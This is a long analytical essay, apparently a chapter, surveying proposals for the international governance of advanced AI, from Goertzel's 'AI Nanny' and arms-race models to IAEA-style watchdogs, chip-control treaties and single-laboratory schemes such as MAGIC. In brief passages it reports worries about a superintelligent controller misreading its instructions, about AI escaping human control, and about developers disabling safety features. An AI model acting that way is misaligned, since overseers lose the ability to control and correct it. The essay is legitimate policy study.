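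In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed building a temporary AI, very close to a singleton, to give people time to work out how to build superintelligence safely. It would be "somewhat" more intelligent than people, by which he meant perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge force of robots, and it would block technologies that threatened its mission. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

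Goertzel accepted that this would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He thought they might do so once the risks became obvious. The Nanny's goals also went far beyond AI and included helping to abolish disease and shortages of food, water and housing. States might keep their parliaments and courts, but they could not overrule the Nanny on any of these matters.

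Somebody would first have to build a powerful AI that reliably keeps to its goals, which is much of the problem the Nanny is meant to give people time to solve. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's machine would itself be superintelligent and hard to control. Goertzel replied to such worries that the Nanny would be open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its instructions, but he conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too. The time limit is also not firm, because *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, his 2012 journal version, allows for a Nanny that holds back superintelligence for ever.

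### Bostrom's case for collaboration

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that countries should work together on superintelligence. Collaboration would reduce haste, leave more resources for safety, make violent conflict less likely and let researchers share ideas about how to control the technology. It would also tend to spread the benefits more fairly. He thought participants could share these benefits without giving up much, because superintelligence might create so much wealth that even a small share would be enormous.

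*AI arms race*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses a mathematical model to show how rivalry can make AI more dangerous. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

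Suppose two teams both know that the leader's skill advantage is *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It gains from doing so if *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore cannot go above *d*/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and if enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

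Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also raise the danger. A joint project could reduce it both by merging some teams and by giving the others a share in its success. More surprisingly, they found that giving teams more information increases the risk. This is a problem for any agency that could inspect AI developers but not restrict them, because each team could learn from published inspection results exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

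The model assumes that teams care only about who wins and whether disaster follows, and it doesn't explain how hostile governments would come to collaborate. Bostrom returned to the question in 2025 and proposed that investors from many countries own shares in the companies developing AGI.

### Regulating research by treaty

Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the regulatory options that others had proposed by 2014. The mildest was to set up review boards, like those that oversee medical research at universities, that could supervise AGI projects, limit their funding or ban them. The American judge Richard Posner had suggested a federal board that would forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Both ideas would leave authority with national institutions.

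The survey calls a proposal by Wilson possibly the most detailed so far. Under a new treaty, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other line of research. If there was, states would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it. The experts would decide only whether a danger was serious enough to act on, and states would still write and enforce the rules themselves. The treaty would also provide for overseeing scientific publications and monitoring the misuse of dangerous technologies.

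In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a single country that stayed out of international regulation could cause a catastrophe, and might try harder to build AGI because others had stopped. Regulation might also fail if AI developers thought the fears overblown and obeyed only the letter of the law. Goertzel and a co-author had suggested that governments would not act until an "AGI Sputnik", a breakthrough that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. By then human-level AI might be close, while a new arms control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not know which approach would work best.

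### An organisation that starts weak

Erdélyi and Goldsmith first proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018 and revised the plan in 2020. They were less concerned with an intelligence explosion than with AI already in use or close to it, including self-driving cars, biased decision systems, surveillance and weapons. Their organisation would therefore have covered much more than the most advanced systems.

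They also gave more thought than earlier writers to how much authority such a body should have when it opens. International law is "harder" when its rules are precise and binding and an outside body can interpret and enforce them. Harder law makes promises more credible, but it has what they call sovereignty costs, meaning that states lose freedom of action, above all when they delegate authority to an outside body.

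Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought states would not at first accept a formal organisation that made binding rules. Military AI and some kinds of data mining directly affect national security, and governments have rarely been willing to share information about technologies that could change their fortunes. Nobody yet knew which uses of AI would need rules, and binding rules are slow to agree and hard to change. The two therefore proposed that the organisation begin informally in a neutral country, with few administrative functions. It would work with companies and academics to issue recommendations, guidelines and standards, which states would be free to ignore. They hoped to reach governments before those governments passed conflicting laws that would be politically difficult to undo.

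In the long run, though, they thought a strong regulator with the power to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would work better. AI could shift the balance of power between countries, so governments would be strongly tempted to cheat, and guidelines would do little to stop those that gained from it. Violations would be hard to spot, especially for poorer countries without the expertise to keep up, and each country's AI policy would affect the others.

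It would be hard to turn the weak body into the strong one. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's main precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a fairly loose trade arrangement that grew into the World Trade Organization, but that took from 1947 to 1995. Other informal bodies have stayed informal, including the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks and has been influential anyway. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also wrote that informal cooperation suits problems where states gain so much by cooperating that few want to cheat, and they expected AI to be the opposite kind of problem. Starting with a weak body would get governments talking sooner, but it would not restrain the governments that most needed it.

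### Nothing to measure and few governments listening

The planners of 1946 could build their scheme around uranium, which inspectors can weigh, but the early writers on AI had no equivalent. Hughes wanted to look for self-willed software, and Shulman and Armstrong would have had to watch computers everywhere. Sotala and Yampolskiy admitted that there was no clear way to define dangerous AGI, but noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Their observation fits frontier AI better than Hughes's belief that there would be no facility to inspect, because developers came to need data centres full of specialised chips. Even so, inspectors must do more than count chips. AMC Insights (2026) points out that sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors must also judge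 whether a capability is dangerous.

Governments showed little interest in controlling advanced AI during most of this period. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI was unlikely to be regulated in the near future because mainstream academics did not consider it a serious threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* predicted that governments would dominate AI development once they took it seriously, and quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman making a similar prediction. Private companies went on to build the leading systems instead.

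Official interest in AI grew towards the end of the 2010s. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, began drafting ethical standards that its members approved in 2021, and France and Canada launched a Global Partnership on AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggested that one of these efforts might take on the role of their proposed organisation. But the efforts dealt mostly with ethics, human rights and economic growth, and none gave an international body the power to inspect an AI developer or stop a training run.

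## The watchdog agency, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call for a body with those powers came from OpenAI, a company that the body would have regulated. On 22 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman and two other leaders of the company wrote in a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The essay describes an international authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely developers deployed a system.

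The authority would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or compute, and smaller projects would need no licences or audits. It would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Each country would settle other questions for itself, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Altman and his co-authors thought tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme workable. They suggested that companies could adopt parts of it voluntarily and individual countries could then put it into law. They did not explain who would run the authority or what would happen if a country defied it.

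António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea three weeks later. China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) quotes him as favouring an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today". In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he was less specific. IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* reports that he welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on the nuclear agency, the UN's aviation agency or the climate panel. The climate panel only advises, the aviation agency audits governments, and the nuclear agency sends inspectors into power stations, so a government could support Guterres's proposal without agreeing to admit inspectors.

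### Four institutions for four jobs

By July 2023, people were asking a single proposed agency to do many things. That month Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the work among four possible institutions.

A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the opportunities and risks, as the climate panel does for global warming. Research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin, though, while the climate panel's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and access to advanced models they need to study how to make AI safe. But companies might refuse that access, and the project might draw scarce safety researchers away from the labs that build the models.

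The Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced systems to countries that cannot afford to develop them, and could also reward states for accepting regulation. But the systems most useful to its members, such as ones that find security flaws in power grids, would also be among the most dangerous if they leaked.

The watchdog in this scheme is the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which Ho and colleagues also call an agency. It would have up to four functions:

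- setting safety standards for how developers build and release AI and how states regulate it
- helping governments put those standards into practice
- monitoring compliance through audits and tests, and issuing certificates or licences
- controlling inputs, which means managing or monitoring the models, compute and data that go into dangerous systems.

Ho and colleagues are confident about standards and practical help, and think the world may need monitoring and control of inputs later. The functions an agency needs depend on why regulation is failing. If governments lack expertise, or write rules that clash by accident, standards and advice may be enough. But standards and advice will do little about a government that weakens its rules to get ahead of a rival. Ho and colleagues think monitoring and control of inputs could help in that case, but those are the functions governments are least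 likely to accept.

Speed is another problem. International standards usually take years, and by the time states agreed on rules for a frontier model, the model might be outdated and available to everyone. A small group of countries could move faster, but others might be less willing to join later if they had no part in writing the rules.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) described one such agency in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify that a state regulates AI properly, and would leave the state to regulate its own companies. It would cover all AI except systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They excluded military AI because arms control is slow and often fails, and because private companies were doing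 most AI development. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government.

The organisation would first work with national regulators to turn whatever states could agree on into minimum standards. A state that wanted a certificate would write those standards into its own law and set up a regulator to enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the regulator should license large models, the companies that train them, and big data centres. Their example of a large model is one trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's current threshold, though they expected the figure to change as algorithms improved. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence, and could lose it for supplying computing power to an unlicensed developer.

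Auditors from the organisation would then check that the state had passed the necessary laws, that its regulator had the capacity to enforce them, and probably that the system worked in practice. If the state passed, it would get its certificate. If it failed, certified states would stop importing goods whose supply chain included any AI from that country, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips and AI models.

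States could go further and make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes a new political decision, and every government would prefer that others bear the cost. If each member's law already contained the penalty, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. But a certificate is worth only as much as the markets it opens, so if one very large economy left, others might follow.

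Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether countries meet the organisation's standards, and can ban the airlines of a country that does not. China and the EU have related rules. The organisation also helps governments comply. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from four countries went there to train staff.

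The International Maritime Organization audits its member states, and the ports of other countries can detain or turn away ships from a state that fails to meet the organization's standards. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey" and a "black" list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It judges each country on 11 outcomes as well as on its laws.

Trager and colleagues report that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded the aviation body, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither figure proves much about the effect of certification. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, and a country can follow every recommendation while criminals continue to launder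 money. Trager and colleagues admit that money laundering is hard to measure. The figures are better evidence that governments will change their laws to keep access to foreign markets.

AI products would be harder to police at the border than planes. Airport officials can easily tell which country an airliner comes from, but a customs officer cannot see whether an uncertified model helped to design a car part or write a program. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to develop as a result.

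### Why certification costs less sovereignty

Under this system, a state delegates only the judgement of whether its regulation is good enough. It still writes its own laws, and its own officials visit the companies. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" that limits how much technical information reaches the international body. States might not need a treaty, because each importing country would be acting under its own law, and world trade rules allow restrictions for safety and national security. A country too small to build its own regulator could choose to delegate more by asking the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

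Even so, a country that depends on foreign markets could hardly refuse a standard it had little part in writing. The leading AI states might worry about who controls the standards. Trager and colleagues point out that the five permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the nuclear agency does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and they are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN.

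Certification also relies on each regulator to be honest about what may be its country's most valuable company. In Iraq in the 1980s, international inspectors missed a secret weapons programme even though they measured nuclear material themselves. Auditors who saw only the regulator's work would have even less direct access to whatever a developer wanted to hide.

### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

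Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor particular companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. This would involve international monitors more directly with developers than certification would, but he regards the difference as one of degree.

The agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test new models. The institutes would agree on testing methods, which governments would turn into standards at the regular international AI summits. The agency could start by comparing what companies had done with what they had promised. Remote monitoring of chips would come later, and visits to data centres last. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. The nuclear agency did not have its model agreement for inspections until thirteen years after it opened.

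Belfield's agency would promote AI as well as police it, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes nuclear energy. It would help its members with skills and computing infrastructure, and support projects that use AI for public goods. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

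Under Belfield's proposal, a country would accept regulation and monitoring in return for chips and a share in the benefits of AI. This bargain is easier to accept than the nuclear one. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised never to build a bomb, but a member of the agency could train frontier models as long as it followed the safety rules.

Controlling advanced AI chips would give the agency more leverage than controlling trade in AI products, because so few companies can make the chips. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item that nuclear exporters restrict. Many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, nearly all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help a government much, since new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. The restriction would also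 leave most of the electronics industry unaffected, because these chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at American export controls, and fears of espionage. The controls already deny China the best chips, so he argues that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. But an agency without China would do nothing to reassure Washington about its main competitor. Withholding chips has also had limited success so far. ChinaTalk estimates that after four years of controls, Chinese developers are still only months behind American ones.

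Belfield expects that big chip importers without effective AI regulation, possibly including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would resent the agreement for dividing the world into states that are allowed to have the technology and states that are not. Critics have long made the same objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield also concedes that the case for all the institutions he proposes would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, meant that developers no longer needed such huge concentrations of chips.

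### A worked example

Suppose a country with one frontier developer joins. The developer has 100,000 chips in one data centre and plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If each chip does a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, the run will take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Before a training run starts, the developer has to satisfy the national regulator. Under Belfield's plan, the developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power station does. During the run, the data centre reports how it is using its chips, and the country's AI safety institute tests the unfinished model.

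The international body would do different work under each proposal. Auditors from Trager and colleagues' organisation would examine the regulator and would not need to enter the data centre. Belfield's agency would monitor the data centre remotely and might send inspectors to pick chips at random and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

If tests after three weeks show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the national regulator orders a halt in both designs. If the developer refuses, the regulator can impose penalties and revoke its licence, and any licensed data centre must then stop supplying it with computing power.

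The harder case is a government that wants the model finished and tells its regulator to do nothing. Neither international body can order the run to stop. Trager and colleagues' organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, after which other states would restrict trade with it. Belfield's agency could declare the country non-compliant, and its members would stop selling it chips. But the 100,000 chips already in the building would keep working, and the run, with only 95 days left, would probably finish before the loss of new chips affected it.

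The penalty therefore works mainly by deterring a government that expects to need the next generation of chips. It is least likely to deter a government that thinks this model will put it permanently ahead. Belfield mentions chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing their permission to run, which would allow a much faster response. If the penalised country were the United States, its allies would have to act against the country that organised the chip controls.

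The authority that OpenAI's leaders imagined in 2023 could have restricted the model's deployment directly. To comply, the country in this example would have had to let an international body overrule its government.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Many experts thought the nuclear agency was the wrong model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those discussing an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

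Soon after the first calls for an agency, Afina and Lewis (2023) made the best-known technical objection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. They pointed out that nuclear weapons require special materials, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of these materials. AI is essentially software that is spreading through every part of society, and anyone can copy an open-source model, so they thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain.

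Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but making it takes physical chips and large amounts of power. If growth continued at the rate he describes, the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Brundage argues that chips are easier to track than nuclear supplies. There are nine nuclear powers, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

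This would work well for large training runs but poorly for what happens afterwards. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a stolen or published copy could be running in thousands of places without inspectors noticing. Brundage, who supports an agency, thinks it could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would find the top hundred much harder. It might also struggle to discover that a company had secretly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The agency would therefore have to do most of its work before a model is released.

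Afina and Lewis also objected that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do. They wanted governments to deal with the harms already affecting minorities and poorer countries. They preferred to have AI products overseen by something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and thorough audits. Internationally, they preferred a body more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Wasil agrees that states would need a stronger consensus about the danger before they created anything like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

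Belfield responds that testing can supply the missing evidence. If safety institutes measure whether a model helps people make biological weapons, governments need not argue about that risk in the abstract. Brundage adds that people already agree on a good deal, since hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make such weapons easy to build. A minimum set of rules could start from there, although it might cover only the most obvious dangers.

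The bombing of Hiroshima also did not by itself settle how countries would control nuclear technology, since the International Atomic Energy Agency opened only twelve years later. A shared fear of AI would help rival countries cooperate, but they would still have to agree on what each should give up.

Wasil's main criticism concerns enforcement. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies can investigate a violation, but serious punishment depends on the great powers, as happened with Iran, Syria and Russia. Trager and colleagues designed their trade penalties partly to avoid that problem. Each country would apply the restrictions under its own law, so no case would have to go to the Security Council. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. However, trade penalties put the most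 pressure on countries that need foreign markets and chips, and the United States and China can resist them better than any other country.

Wasil still sees value in inspection, because reliable facts help governments negotiate and an AI agreement need only last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems. Brundage concludes from the Iranian case that an agency may be necessary but could never be sufficient.

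Brundage also worries about speed. The Iran deal was meant to leave about a year to react, but some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, which is too little time for an international board to meet. He suggests that AI auditors might eventually do the monitoring instead, provided that all sides trusted them.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors' other employers

Inspectors come from many countries, and some might take what they learned home. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that states have used the nuclear agency to acquire technical secrets. AI developers could lose a lot from such leaks. If a company found an algorithm that made training ten times more efficient, a rival who heard of it could do ten times as much training on the same chips.

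Certification avoids much of the problem by keeping international staff away from the companies, but whoever writes the standards may still need some secret knowledge. An organisation that sets a limit in FLOP needs to know what a developer can achieve with that much compute, which depends on the best current algorithms. Trager and colleagues think it could often estimate this from a model's training compute and test scores, without seeing the algorithms. Other standards, such as a test of whether a chatbot will give instructions for a terrorist attack, may require little secret knowledge.

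The nuclear agency faced a similar difficulty after 1991, when it began to use information from national intelligence services. It restricted that information to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements, and punished leaks. States could also brief the director general in private. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments shared more as a result. An AI organisation could copy these measures, or it could adopt a standard that a leading state recommended without learning the technical reasons for it. The second option would keep those reasons secret, but other countries would have to trust the leading state's recommendation.

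Belfield's agency would be more exposed because its inspectors might enter data centres. He would limit them to checking hardware at the largest sites, and rely where possible on remote methods that show whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. Even so, Trager and colleagues expect leading states to sometimes refuse to share information with an agency when sharing it would benefit the public.

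### An agency without the power to inspect

The lawyer Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who both worked on the advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023, returned to the idea in July 2026. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments regulate and give them somewhere to share information about frontier risks. Chesterman and Hall stress that the agency would not license every model, and they do not ask for it to have the right to enter data centres or restrict a system's deployment. It would have much less formal power than OpenAI's leaders had asked for in 2023.

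Altman's position had also changed. That same month he proposed a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum, and Chesterman and Hall complain that he did not mention the UN. They object to letting a few companies and powerful states set the terms for other countries that will be affected by them.

Chesterman and Hall would start the agency without waiting for every country to agree. Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and other willing states could found it with scientists, civil society groups and companies, and the United States and China could join later. They argue that all governments share the problem of supervising powerful private companies, so the main divide is between public and private power, not between East and West.

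This seems a practical way to start, since such a coalition could share test results and train regulators without permission from the United States or China. It could do much less about a dangerous training run, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Those developers could ignore it unless its members made access to their markets depend on its standards, as certification would.

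## One shared laboratory for advanced AI, 2023 to 2025

A watchdog agency would leave frontier AI development to the companies that do it now. Other proposals would have governments develop it together, and many of these are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a public research centre that works alongside private companies, while others want a single laboratory that replaces them.

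### How CERN works

European governments founded CERN in the 1950s. According to Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (2017), they wanted to restore Europe's scientific pre-eminence after the war and get its states to collaborate peacefully.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote on a governing council. The council settles most questions by simple majority. It needs a two-thirds majority to pass a budget or appoint a director-general, and every member must agree before a new country can join. Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, and the council can cap any member's share of a programme's cost. A country that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

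CERN's members pool decisions about money and research, and they delegate the running of the laboratory to staff who may not take instructions from any government. They give up very little else. A member can choose which programmes to pay for, as long as it joins at least one of the basic ones. It can withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security, and it can do whatever physics it likes at home. CERN has to try not to duplicate work that its members' own laboratories are doing. It has the largest accelerators because they are so expensive, and no law stops anyone from building a bigger one.

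The CERN model appeals to people who worry about AI because countries that had recently been at war split the cost of equipment that few could afford alone, and scientists from all of them use it. But CERN must stay out of military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them available, and both rules suit AI badly. An AI laboratory that published everything would give away its model weights and training methods. Its models would also have military and commercial value from the start, which is rarely true of discoveries about subatomic particles.

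Brundage argues for a shared project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He compares AI development to a world in which each builder puts up a building alone, without all the necessary skills, because builders are not allowed to team up or don't trust each other's countries. The best security engineer can help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. If the experts worked on a single project with a large lead, he argues, they could slow down when safety required it, because a small rival that ignored safety altogether would still be too far behind to win.

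Brundage proposes that companies and countries first design chips and data centres that are very hard to steal from, since thieves would otherwise take whatever the project invented. They would next agree on a safety plan, and only then train systems well beyond human intelligence and distribute smaller versions around the world. He admits that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves most of the important choices open, including which countries would belong, whether the project would start from existing companies, and whether it would replace them.

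### A research centre beside private companies

The open version of the idea has its strongest support in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out a design for an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and connect basic research with practical uses. Much of its structure comes from ARPA, the American agency that funds risky research. Some founding members would come from outside the EU, and several tiers of membership would allow others to join later.

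CFG's *CERN for AI* argues that making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU cannot leave it to foreign companies or rely on regulation alone. CFG also hopes start-ups will form around the centre and make Europe less dependent on others.

Members of a centre like this would have to provide little besides money. They would share control of one laboratory, and companies everywhere could continue their work as before. The centre might discover safety methods that those companies would use, but it could not make them delay that work until it had results.

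### MAGIC, the only laboratory allowed

In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* a body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They thought that testing finished models would come too late, because a system might improve rapidly during training, so somebody would have to watch the training constantly and be ready to stop it. They concluded that all such work must happen in one place and that states must ban it everywhere else.

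Member states would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC. They would order cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to refuse any above that limit, and would check that other members did the same. In the longer run, they would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also stop exporting the chips, and the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue without restriction.

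*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper, adds a second, lower limit. Developers working between the two limits would have to show a regulator certified by MAGIC that their system was acceptably safe, and MAGIC would have no authority over systems below the lower limit. MAGIC would set and update the upper limit. It would also maintain an emergency system for halting training or withdrawing a model already in use, and governments would hold drills. In one suggested drill, officials would have ChatGPT taken offline for a few minutes.

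Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues cite, tenfold every two years, it would have to fall about thirtyfold in three years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. In 2023, a developer would have needed about 390 chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Three years later, a dozen of the same chips could reach the equivalent limit in a month. MAGIC's monopoly would therefore become harder to enforce the longer its research took.

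Researchers at the laboratory would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within known bounds. They would first try to match existing capabilities with a system they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make their systems more capable. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there was little evidence that safer designs would work. They also warn that a method for getting the same capability from a smaller model could be dangerous if it leaked, because someone could apply it to the largest models.

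MAGIC would therefore be one of the most secure places on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and would be barred from similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They argue that large projects can keep secrets, because the US military hid the nature of the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies inside the project were passing its secrets to Moscow, which makes the example less reassuring.

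All countries could join MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that inclusion conflicts with security, so they propose that as many states as possible join the moratorium but only a small, carefully vetted group do the most sensitive research. Most members would give up the right to develop frontier AI and get little or no access to the work that replaced it. In return, they would be safer and receive a share of the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, which MAGIC could give to every member at almost no extra cost. Later, general-purpose systems might automate much of the economy, and members would share the profits fairly. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what a fair share is, how members would vote, or who would choose the director, all of which the founders of CERN settled in their treaty.

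They also say that they do not address whether states would agree to any of this or what laws a ban would need. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries might impose national bans first and then turn them into a treaty. Miotti suggests offering members technical expertise as a reward and pressuring other countries through export controls and sanctions. He hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the 2023 summit, but they did not.

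The United States would have had to give up the most, since a handful of American companies led the field. In 1946 it had offered to give up a lead that the government itself held, but MAGIC would have required it to shut down private companies' frontier work and hand that work to a body it might share with China.

Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, describes some of the missing institutions. His organisation would belong to the UN system and have a general assembly, an executive council, and separate boards for science and ethics. It would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international programme that included the leading existing projects. Companies could still sell products based on the results. Christoph expects the organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational. His technical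 definition of AGI development includes training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²² FLOP. This threshold is less than a tenth of MAGIC's limit, and OpenAI had already passed it in 2020 with GPT-3, which was far from being AGI.

### Hogarth, Hassabis and *A Narrow Path*

MAGIC developed an idea that Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, had published in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Hogarth, who later chaired the UK government's AI Safety Institute, called his idea "the Island". As Wasil describes it, a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility, and states would prohibit such research anywhere else. Hogarth objected that a few private companies were making decisions, without democratic oversight, that could affect every life on Earth.

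Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supports something similar for a shorter period. Wasil quotes him as saying that a CERN for AI would be the "best path for the final few years" before AGI. That could mean companies competing until AGI was close and then working together on the last and most dangerous steps. In that remark, he doesn't say whether anyone who refused to join would have to stop. It would also be hard to know when the final years had begun, and a company that thought it was about to win would have the least reason to merge with its rivals.

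Hassabis himself doubts whether governments would cooperate. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he says that rules for AI must be international, but that the world's record on climate change "doesn't bode well". When Perrigo asked him what kept him up at night, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he named cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the final steps to AGI. His detailed plan of July 2026 is for a different sort of body, an American organisation paid for by the industry and answerable to the US government. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew.

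*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a shared laboratory called GUARD, but only after countries pass laws meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those controls in place. In the last phase, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to design AI that people can control. Because national laws would come first, the race could stop before the laboratory was running. But the main AI powers would have to restrict their own developers before any international body could assure them that the others were doing the same.

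### Should one laboratory be exempt?

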